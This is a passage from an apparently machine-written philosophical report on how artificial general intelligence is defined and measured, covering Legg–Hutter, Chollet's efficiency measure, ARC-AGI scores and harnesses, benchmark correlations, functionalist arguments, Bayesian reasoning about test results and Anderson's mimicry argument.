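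Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They call their approach "unabashedly functional", and tell Block that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Their stated goal of building powerful and flexible machines is a good reason to be interested in an agent's score, but it does not show that the score measures intelligence, which is what Block disputes.

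They also refuse to add a limit on computing resources, the obvious way to exclude the table. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to awarding extra intelligence for efficiency, but a weaker one to Shieber's condition, which awards nothing for a small brain and only excludes storage that grows exponentially.

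Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. An environment's complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. The measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

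### Chollet on skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. He argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task. They can build in the knowledge themselves, as when an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution into a program, or they can supply enormous amounts of training data.

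He illustrates the second way with a program that stores many situations from a video game and a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough examples, the program could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would have almost no ability to cope with anything different. OpenAI Five is a real example. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

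Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over all tasks in a chosen range and over the different courses of training a system might receive. The value of a task reflects how much we care about it, and skill is the standard the system reaches. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments. A system has extensive priors for a task if a short program could turn its initial state into a solution.

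*Generalisation difficulty* is how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is to label positive numbers "true". If the correct label for −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right. A task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest solution that works in training also works in the test.

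Suppose two systems learn the same board game to the same standard. For both, the value and the skill are 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needs 1.1 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. They play equally well, but the first is three times as intelligent by Chollet's measure. A third system that started with the solution stored would score almost nothing, because its priors would be close to 1 and it would have nothing left to work out.

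This measure still relies on outputs, because skill is a score on test situations. But it also counts the system's priors and experience, so it can distinguish two systems that currently behave identically. It does not require any particular process, since two learners with very different algorithms get the same score if they reach the same skill from the same priors and experience.

Chollet's formula also does not exclude every lookup table. It penalises a table that programmers fill with answers they have thought up, because such a table contains a great deal of information about the tasks. But a short procedure generates McDermott's compiled table from an intelligent program, so the shortest program that produces the table is only slightly longer than that program, however large the table is. If the original program were a good general learner, the formula would attribute hardly any more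 prior knowledge to the table than to the learner.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. An expert doctor who has stopped learning new skills is presumably still intelligent. Chollet could answer that the doctor shows intelligence whenever a patient fits no familiar pattern.

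### Human abilities as a yardstick

Definitions of AGI tend to compare machines with people. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) hold that a definition should focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system could be an AGI without thinking or understanding in a human-like way. This is a decision about what the term "AGI" should cover. Someone could accept it for practical purposes and still agree with Block that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced.

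The framework separates depth of performance from breadth. Depth has five levels: "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". A system can reach any of them in a narrow area or across a wide range of tasks. A chess program, for example, might be superhuman but narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the framework adds autonomy as a third dimension and ties the levels to human percentiles. It also notes that Morris and colleagues list requirements for future benchmarks but do not supply a set of tests that anyone could run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the framework a first step and proposes a more detailed map of cognitive abilities for evaluating AI systems.

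Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) did propose a set of tests. They define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To specify what that includes, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from correlations between test scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, lists the ten areas that they test:

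- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning and working memory;
- storing long-term memories and retrieving them;
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

Each area counts equally, and the overall score is the average. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%, where 100% represents the well-educated adult.

Some of these names sound like parts of a mechanism, but the tests measure only what a system does. A system can show that it stores long-term memories by using them later, whether it keeps them in its weights or in a file. GPT-5's score of zero for storage suggests that a performance test can reveal a missing capacity without anyone looking inside the system.

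Fourati objects to the averaging, because it lets great strength in one area make up for complete failure in another. He replaces the average with a family of generalised means:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in the *n* areas, and *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. The table compares two systems that have the same average:

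| Scores in two areas | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |

Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

The case for some penalty is strong, since someone who can never form a new memory is severely impaired however much they already know. But the size of Fourati's penalty is partly arbitrary. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. For a system that scores zero in one of ten areas, using a number 1,000 times larger would roughly double the geometric mean without any change in the system, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

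Fourati also supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. He reports that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. But the percentages he compares are on different scales, and scores on the puzzles have since risen sharply.

### ARC-AGI and the software around a model

ARC-AGI began as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Chollet introduced in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence. A typical task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the tasks to be new to developers and to require only knowledge that people probably have from birth, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. He did not want them to depend on language or on learned symbols such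 as arrows.

Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported a top score of 3.0% in May 2025. The results OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 include a score of 95.0%.

These percentages do not measure intelligence as Chollet defined it, because they record skill without dividing it by priors and experience. He wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models have far more, because they are trained on huge amounts of text. The rise from 3.0% to 95.0% might come from more efficient learning, from skill that developers produced with training data, or from both, and the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

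ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says people can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the environment. The lower score comes from a standard harness that is not tailored to any company's models, and the foundation uses this score to compare models. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's *context*, the material available to it at each step.

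Both scores are correct, but they belong to different systems. In Legg and Hutter's terms, an agent is whatever turns a history into an action. The model with the standard harness and the model with OpenAI's features respond differently to some histories, so they are two agents that share a component. The standard harness is software too, so 62.7% is not the score of the model by itself. Likewise, a person might solve puzzles much better with a notebook than without one, and we would have to say which performance we were interested in.

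A system's outputs therefore depend on both the model and its surrounding software, and a claim about the system's intelligence should specify both. Applying Chollet's measure also requires establishing how much knowledge of the task the software contains. General tools for keeping track of past events would help with many tasks, whereas a stored strategy for a particular environment would be another way to increase skill without increasing intelligence as Chollet defines it.

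### Comparing scores across different kinds of system

A single scale of intelligence for people, animals and machines requires more than a shared set of tests. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions on whether such a scale is possible. *Realists* hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, which systems have to different degrees. *Pluralists* hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and no common standard can rank them.

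One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This works very well in a desert but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks and obstacles matter more. Realists answer that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem of planning a path. Pluralists reply that human observers impose the description "planning a path", and that ants and people face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings.

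Even if the problems are the same, someone has to decide how much each environment counts. Suppose one navigator scores 0.9 in deserts and 0.2 in forests, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If both environments count equally, the second ranks higher, 0.60 to 0.55. If deserts make up three-quarters of the total, the first ranks higher, 0.725 to 0.55. The ranking therefore depends on the weights as well as on facts about the navigators.

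Legg and Hutter try to solve this problem by weighting environments by simplicity, while Chollet makes the choice of tasks an explicit part of his measure. Oldenburg and colleagues classify both as realist. The label suits Legg and Hutter better, because Chollet says intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks and rejects universal intelligence as a goal for AI research. He does think systems can be compared within a given range.

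Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, any species that has survived is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Researchers who take a moderate position avoid this by comparing systems on stated tasks with stated weights, without claiming that the result measures a universal capacity. Similarly, runners with very different styles can still compare their marathon times.

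Another reason psychologists combine people's scores on different tests is that the scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on a core set of five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in people. He cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the figure was 66%. They preferred to say that the benchmarks measure achievement, not intelligence.

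As with Spearman's and Thomson's theories of human scores, a strong general factor does not show that a single ability produces the results. AI models also have a source of correlation that people lack, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors. Imagine eight models that take a maths test and a coding test:

| Generation | Scores (maths, coding) |
|---|---|
| Old | (25, 25), (25, 35), (35, 25), (35, 35) |
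| New | (75, 75), (75, 85), (85, 75), (85, 85) |

Within each generation, a model's maths score does not help predict its coding score. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.96, because the new models are better at both. Krakauer adds that models train on overlapping collections of text and that companies work to improve their results on known benchmarks, both of which could also make scores rise together.

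He partly controls for the effect of time by analysing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that the newest models were becoming more specialised, as some developers concentrated on long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but the 64% figure is very uncertain. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variance, whatever their scores.

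The correlations determine what else we can infer from a score. Chollet notes that nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used general abilities to learn it and can probably learn many other things, but Deep Blue's victories did not support the same inference. Legg and Hutter similarly note that IQ tests are designed on the assumption that the person is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. A person and a machine with the same score have performed equally well on that test, but we need separate evidence for each kind of system to predict their other abilities.

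## The argument from functionalism to behavioural benchmarks of AGI

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argue that AGI already exists because current large language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They rely on what the models can do, regardless of the process behind it, so their argument is a good case for testing how far functionalism and multiple realisability justify judging AGI by behaviour.

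### The argument in five steps

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They then describe general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, where breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within each domain. They set no exact threshold, because they think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

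Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains what they think general intelligence does not require. A system can have it without being perfect, without mastering every subject and without surpassing people. Nor does it have to work as people do, because the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. The evidence comes at three levels:

- *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
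- *Expert level*: gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because so few people reach it. They don't consider any single test decisive, but they think the evidence accumulates. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their comparison with how we judge other people, whose intelligence we infer from conversation and problem-solving without trying to "peer inside their heads".

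Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism. As a functionalist argument, it has five steps:

1. General intelligence is a functional capacity.
2. Functional capacities can have many different realisers.
3. General intelligence therefore requires no particular process, including the human one.
4. A system that has general intelligence will show it in its behaviour.
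5. Broad success in behaviour is therefore sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but it does not imply that every kind of system could be intelligent. Block accepted that Martians with unfamiliar minds could be intelligent, but denied that a lookup table could be.

Salvaggio describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. In this report's terms, that is the behavioural view. A causal-role functionalist could accept the argument's first three steps but still want to know about a system's internal states before drawing the conclusion.

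### Which capacity the models are supposed to have

Chen and colleagues make step 1 more specific when they answer objections. Critics point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. The two masters have equal skill, but the faster learner would be more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A benchmark of present skill could therefore be a good test of general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it but a poor test of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

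Some critics say that language models have no internal representation of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this definition, testers can determine whether a system has a world model from its outputs, provided they ask the right questions. The network that predicted planetary orbits would have looked competent to anyone who asked only about orbits, but it failed when researchers had it predict forces.

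Chen and colleagues have more difficulty justifying the exclusion of motor abilities. They say that requiring such abilities would be biased, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, since their starting definition refers to the tasks that people can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, leaving them out requires a better reason than the complaint that critics are too focused on humans. The word "almost" in the definition allows Chen and colleagues to leave out some tasks, but does not determine which ones.

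*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Like the pluralists, they think any single scale would depend on arbitrary choices about how to weight goals and environments.

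All of this is consistent with step 1, because a capacity can be functional and still come in many degrees and varieties. But it weakens the appeal to clear cases. A person and a pocket calculator are easy to classify because a person has a familiar mixture of abilities and a calculator has only one. A model that solves olympiad problems but makes mistakes a child would avoid doesn't closely resemble either.

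### Unfamiliar ways of solving a problem

Critics often argue that a language model's success does not count because the model works so differently from a person. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call this *mechanistic chauvinism*, the view that any substantial difference from the human strategy proves that a model lacks real competence, even when it performs as well as people do.

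Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. Suppose a language model learns an algorithm that adds any two numbers, but not the one people use. They say the model is competent at addition, and could even be better at it than people are. A model that stored a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it could not apply its stored answers to new cases. For them, competence depends on whether the computations are general and flexible. This is a condition on the process, so their view is closer to Block's psychologism than to the behavioural view, but it does not exclude a process merely for being unlike ours.

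They also warn against defining a competence partly by its physical material. If addition required neurons by definition, no silicon machine could add, and no experiment would be relevant. They prefer to set the material aside, compare algorithms and treat what language models can do as an empirical question.

A related objection is that a language model "just predicts the next word". In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply by comparing this training to evolution. Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, so someone could equally say that people are "just next-child producers", yet this simple objective produced complex creatures. Similarly, predicting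 text written by people could push a model to learn something about the goals that led them to write it.

Hussain and colleagues add that the objection is out of date, because developers now train models further with human feedback and with rewards for correct answers. They admit that training on prediction still uses most of the data and computing power, but note that some influential theories describe the brain itself as a prediction machine.

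Their reply removes a bad reason for denying that models think, but they do not claim to give a reason for believing that models do. A simple objective can produce a complicated system that reasons well or one that imitates reasoning badly, and we cannot tell from the objective which of these a developer has built.

### Reasoning backwards from success

Step 4 moves from intelligence to behaviour, and step 5 moves from behaviour back to intelligence. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine a similar reversal in neuroscience. Researchers build an artificial network, find that its results correlate with human behaviour or brain scans, and conclude that it works as people do. Guest and Martin accept that a network that worked as people do should produce matching results. But inferring from matching results that the network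 works as people do commits the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. Rain makes streets wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street cleaner may have just passed.

They illustrate the fallacy with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so anyone who studied the chip to understand the clockwork would be badly misled.

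Guest and Martin also notice that researchers treat failures differently from successes. An experimenter can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers usually respond to such errors by changing the network's design or training, and seldom conclude that it is not a good model of human vision.

The clock example is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues than to neuroscientists, because both clocks tell the time and Chen and colleagues never claim that language models work the way brains do. If general intelligence is like telling the time, internal differences do not matter. But even if an intelligent system would succeed, it still does not follow that a successful system is intelligent, because an unintelligent one might succeed too.

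*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies Guest and Martin's reasoning to language models and calls multiple realisability a particular problem for black boxes, systems whose workings we cannot see. Researchers often address this problem by gathering other information about the mechanism. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) similarly argues that one can accept multiple realisability and still regard evidence about mechanisms as relevant to psychology.

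Chen and colleagues can answer that they are weighing evidence, not offering a proof. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin classifies the inference from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. Detectives and doctors routinely reason this way. How well it works here depends on what else could explain the models' success.

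### The reply from different processes

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from photographs that did not, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. They say this success does not imply any abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. Success on new questions can show that an animal has learned more than a list of answers, but not that it can do other kinds of task.

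Their more recent evidence comes from a study that compared how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take this as a case of matching outputs that concealed different processes. But expressed confidence is also an output, so the study found a difference in behaviour that a comparison of verdicts alone had missed. This supports finer behavioural tests at least as much as it supports looking inside the models.

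Much of the rest of their case also concerns behaviour. They say that models become unreliable when test conditions change slightly, lack lasting goals, and depend on people to set tasks and correct errors. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, although productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt a technology and what they use it for. They take their definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter, whose formula doesn't depend on the process that produces an agent's behaviour. So their disagreement with Chen and colleagues is largely about whether the models' success is broad and reliable enough.

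Further testing can settle that kind of disagreement, and the answer may change quickly, as the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests.

### Three explanations of one score

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the problem of rival explanations more precise. Suppose a model passes a test, and there are three possible explanations:

- *Solver*: the model works out answers by a method that applies to the whole class of problems.
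- *Recall*: it repeats answers that it memorised in training.
- *Shortcut*: it relies on a superficial feature that often goes with the right answer, such as the length of the options in a multiple-choice question.

A researcher starts with probabilities of 0.3 for the solver, 0.4 for recall and 0.3 for the shortcut. The test has been public for years, and a model of any of the three kinds would pass it nine times out of ten. To update on a pass, the researcher multiplies each starting probability by 0.9, which gives 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27, and then divides each result by their total, 0.90. This gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so passing the test has not changed the probabilities. Another hundred tests that all three kinds of model were equally likely to pass would not change them either.

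Now the researcher writes a test with new items, on which memorised answers are almost useless and the superficial feature is less reliable. The model passes:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.25 |

The probability that the model is a solver rises from 0.30 to about 0.70, though the researcher has looked only at outputs. If the model passes a second new test, and each kind of model's chance of passing it does not depend on the first result, the probability rises to about 0.89. Behavioural evidence can therefore be strong when the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

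Multiple realisability affects this calculation by allowing for more than one kind of solver. Suppose the researcher divides the initial 0.30 into 0.05 for a method like the human one and 0.25 for unfamiliar general methods. Before either test, a colleague proves that the model does not use the human method. That removes the 0.05, and the probability of a solver falls only to 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.26, whereas a mechanistic chauvinist would have reduced it to zero.

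But somebody who doubted that many general methods exist might assign 0.28 of the 0.30 to the human method and only 0.02 to all the others. The same discovery would then reduce the probability of a solver to about 0.03. Whether "it doesn't work like us" is a good objection therefore depends on how many ways there are to solve the problems, which is what Cao and the defenders of multiple realisability disagree about.

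But some processes can pass a test without any general method, and anyone who stresses that many processes can yield the same outputs must count these too. The more ways there are to pass without solving the problems, the weaker the evidence that a system which passes has solved them, unless the researcher can design items on which those other ways would fail.

### Judging other people

Chen and colleagues think that we should apply the same standard to machines as to people, and that we normally credit people with intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided. Maudlin replies that we know more about other people than just how they behave. When a person without a phone solves a problem, we know a human brain produced the answer. We understand intelligence first through our own case, and attribute it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something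 suitably similar.

He compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple. If we knew that skilled people had spent years making imitation apples, and that the shop might stock them, a quick look would no longer be enough, even though the apples would look the same as before.

The same point holds in the Bayesian example. Suppose a student who has never seen the public test passes it under supervision. We might start with probabilities of 0.90 for the solver, 0.02 for recall and 0.08 for the shortcut, since people cannot memorise much of the internet. A pass does not change these probabilities, just as it did not for the model. It is therefore reasonable, and not biased against machines, to believe that the student can solve the problems and to be doubtful about the model, even though they have the same score.

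In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a post about his own letter to *Nature*, Vannacci goes further and calls the symmetry between human minds and language models fictitious, because the two are not directly comparable. This claim is too strong if it means that no behavioural evidence could apply to both. Two new tests bring the probability that the model is a solver close to the student's initial probability. A system's origin affects how much evidence we need, but it need not determine the conclusion in advance.

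Another commenter asked Maudlin whether a system unlike us could ever perform so well that he would call it intelligent on that basis alone. He said no, because the lookup table produces good outputs without being intelligent. The lookup table is a counterexample to the behavioural definition, but it does not show that good outputs can never make intelligence highly probable. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe, and he cites language models as proof. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

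He would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it presumably evolved somewhat as we did. If it evolved, it is less likely that somebody designed it to look intelligent. Its evolution would be weaker evidence that it thinks as we do, because Block's Martians could have evolved too.

### Tests that developers aim for

Salvaggio makes a similar complaint about language models, which he says engineers built for the task of "deceiving functionalists". He argues that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

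Building to a test can make sense when the test measures what the builders want. Engineers who want a bridge to carry forty tonnes can test it with a forty-tonne load. Salvaggio accepts something close to this for programming. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He objects when a test is meant to be a sign of something further. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but he thinks current models do not behave that way in respects that matter to legal practice, such as valuing the truth.

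His charge is more convincing as a complaint about weak evidence than about logic. Suppose developers train the model on close copies of the new items before the researcher uses them. A model that relies on recall or a shortcut might then pass 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a solver. The products become 0.255, 0.32 and 0.24, and a pass raises the probability that the model is a solver only from 0.30 to 0.31. The model could still be intelligent, but the test has lost most of its power to show it. The researcher can recover some of that power by keeping items secret or writing them after training has finished.

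A behaviourist would add that a system with the right output profile is intelligent, whatever its designers intended. This answers Salvaggio only if the tests sample that profile fairly.

### From one ability to many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that success on IQ puzzles indicates the same wider abilities in a machine as it may in a person. Chollet made the same point about chess. Even a model that can almost certainly solve mathematical problems might be poor at planning a journey.

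Multiple realisability makes this problem worse for step 5. We have reason to expect intelligent machines to share our pattern of abilities if they share our process, but we lose that reason if their process is very different. Kim similarly argued that findings about one realiser of a property may not apply to another. A defender of AGI who emphasises how differently machines can think therefore cannot also interpret a machine's high score by what it would mean for a human.

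Chen and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty because they look for success in each of many domains rather than inferring one ability from another. But their evidence covers only a sample of domains. To extend the conclusion to untested tasks, they need evidence that abilities occur together in machines of this kind. Without it, they can claim that models have shown many abilities, but they have less reason to expect models to succeed at the next unfamiliar task.

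### Strange mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the argument, sometimes made by critics, that a single absurd error shows that a model cannot be generally intelligent. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with failures on tasks that most people find easy. If they are right, even a very capable system will sometimes make ridiculous mistakes.

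Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after an alteration that people cannot see. Some critics conclude that the classifiers understand nothing about the objects and apply superficial statistical rules. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of these images that people cannot see. This suggests that the classifiers use a method unlike ours, which works well on most pictures but fails on some that we find easy. People are susceptible to optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that we lack general intelligence.

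But failures should count as evidence. If the model in the Bayesian example had failed the first test of new items, the probability that it was a solver would have dropped from 0.30 to about 0.07. That drop is justified only if the researcher has the pass rates right. If an awkward answer format halves every kind of model's chance of passing, a failure reduces the probability only to about 0.21, because even a good solver would often fail.

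Millière and Rathkopf call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, when something irrelevant to the competence may have caused it. They give several examples:

- *An extra demand.* Researchers can ask a model which is the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check directly which sentence the model treats as more probable. The direct method often gives better results, because judging sentences on request is a further skill.
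- *Unequal instructions.* In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.
- *Too little computation.* One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". After a few internal steps it preferred the answer "jars", and after more steps it preferred "glow sticks".

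*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same lesson about tests of whether a system understands false beliefs. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet still give the correct completion a higher probability.

It can be hard to decide whether a demand is irrelevant. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The models matched or beat the average person. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People also have to keep track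 of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they go.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating a demand as irrelevant to a competence if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. The drop in the models' scores could come from a weakness in analogy or in counting, so applying this criterion requires evidence about which parts of the models caused the errors.

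## Identifying the process behind a test score

Researchers who want to know how a system produces its answers can start by collecting more data on its behaviour, such as reaction times, mistakes and answers to new questions. Psychologists tried this in the 1970s to settle a disagreement about whether people store mental images in a form like pictures or as abstract descriptions, called propositions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that psychologists could never tell which view was right from behavioural data alone.

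### Anderson's mimicry argument

A representation affects behaviour only through the processes that use it, so an experiment always tests the two together. Anderson described such a pair with three operations:

- *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal representation.
- *T* transforms one internal representation into another.
- *D* decodes a representation into a response.

The response to *S* is then *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). Experimenters observe only the stimulus, the response and the time between them.

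Suppose a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, and a rule *f* translates each representation of the first theory into one of the rival's. The translation must also be computable in reverse, which we can write as *f*⁻¹. The rival theory can then use these operations:

- *E*\*: encode the stimulus as the first theory does, then apply *f*.
- *T*\*: apply *f*⁻¹, then *T*, then *f*.
- *D*\*: apply *f*⁻¹, then *D*.

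Each reverse translation cancels the forward translation before it, so the rival responds to every stimulus as the original does. Anderson also assumed that the rival works fast enough to fit its translations into the time the original step takes, so its reaction times match too.

The rival theory can be simpler than this recipe suggests. In experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. Under a picture theory, they might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. Under a propositional theory, they might store a list of lines, their lengths and the letter's angle of tilt, and reduce the angle a little at a time. If the tilt is 120° and each step removes 10°, both processes take 12 steps, and neither requires any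 translation.

The proof holds only if the rival preserves every distinction the original makes. A representation that records only a letter's shape cannot mimic one that also records its colour if people's responses depend on colour.

The mimic must also take a step for each step of the original. Anderson accepted that this makes the difference between them almost meaningless at a useful level of abstraction. A causal-role functionalist could say they are one process in two notations. Insertion sort and merge sort do not correspond step for step, since they make very different numbers of comparisons on a reversed list. Anderson suggested in a footnote that behaviour may leave processes uncertain too, but his proof is about representations. It therefore gives less support than it might seem to the claim that very different processes cannot be distinguished by behaviour.

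### Pylyshyn's stronger equivalence

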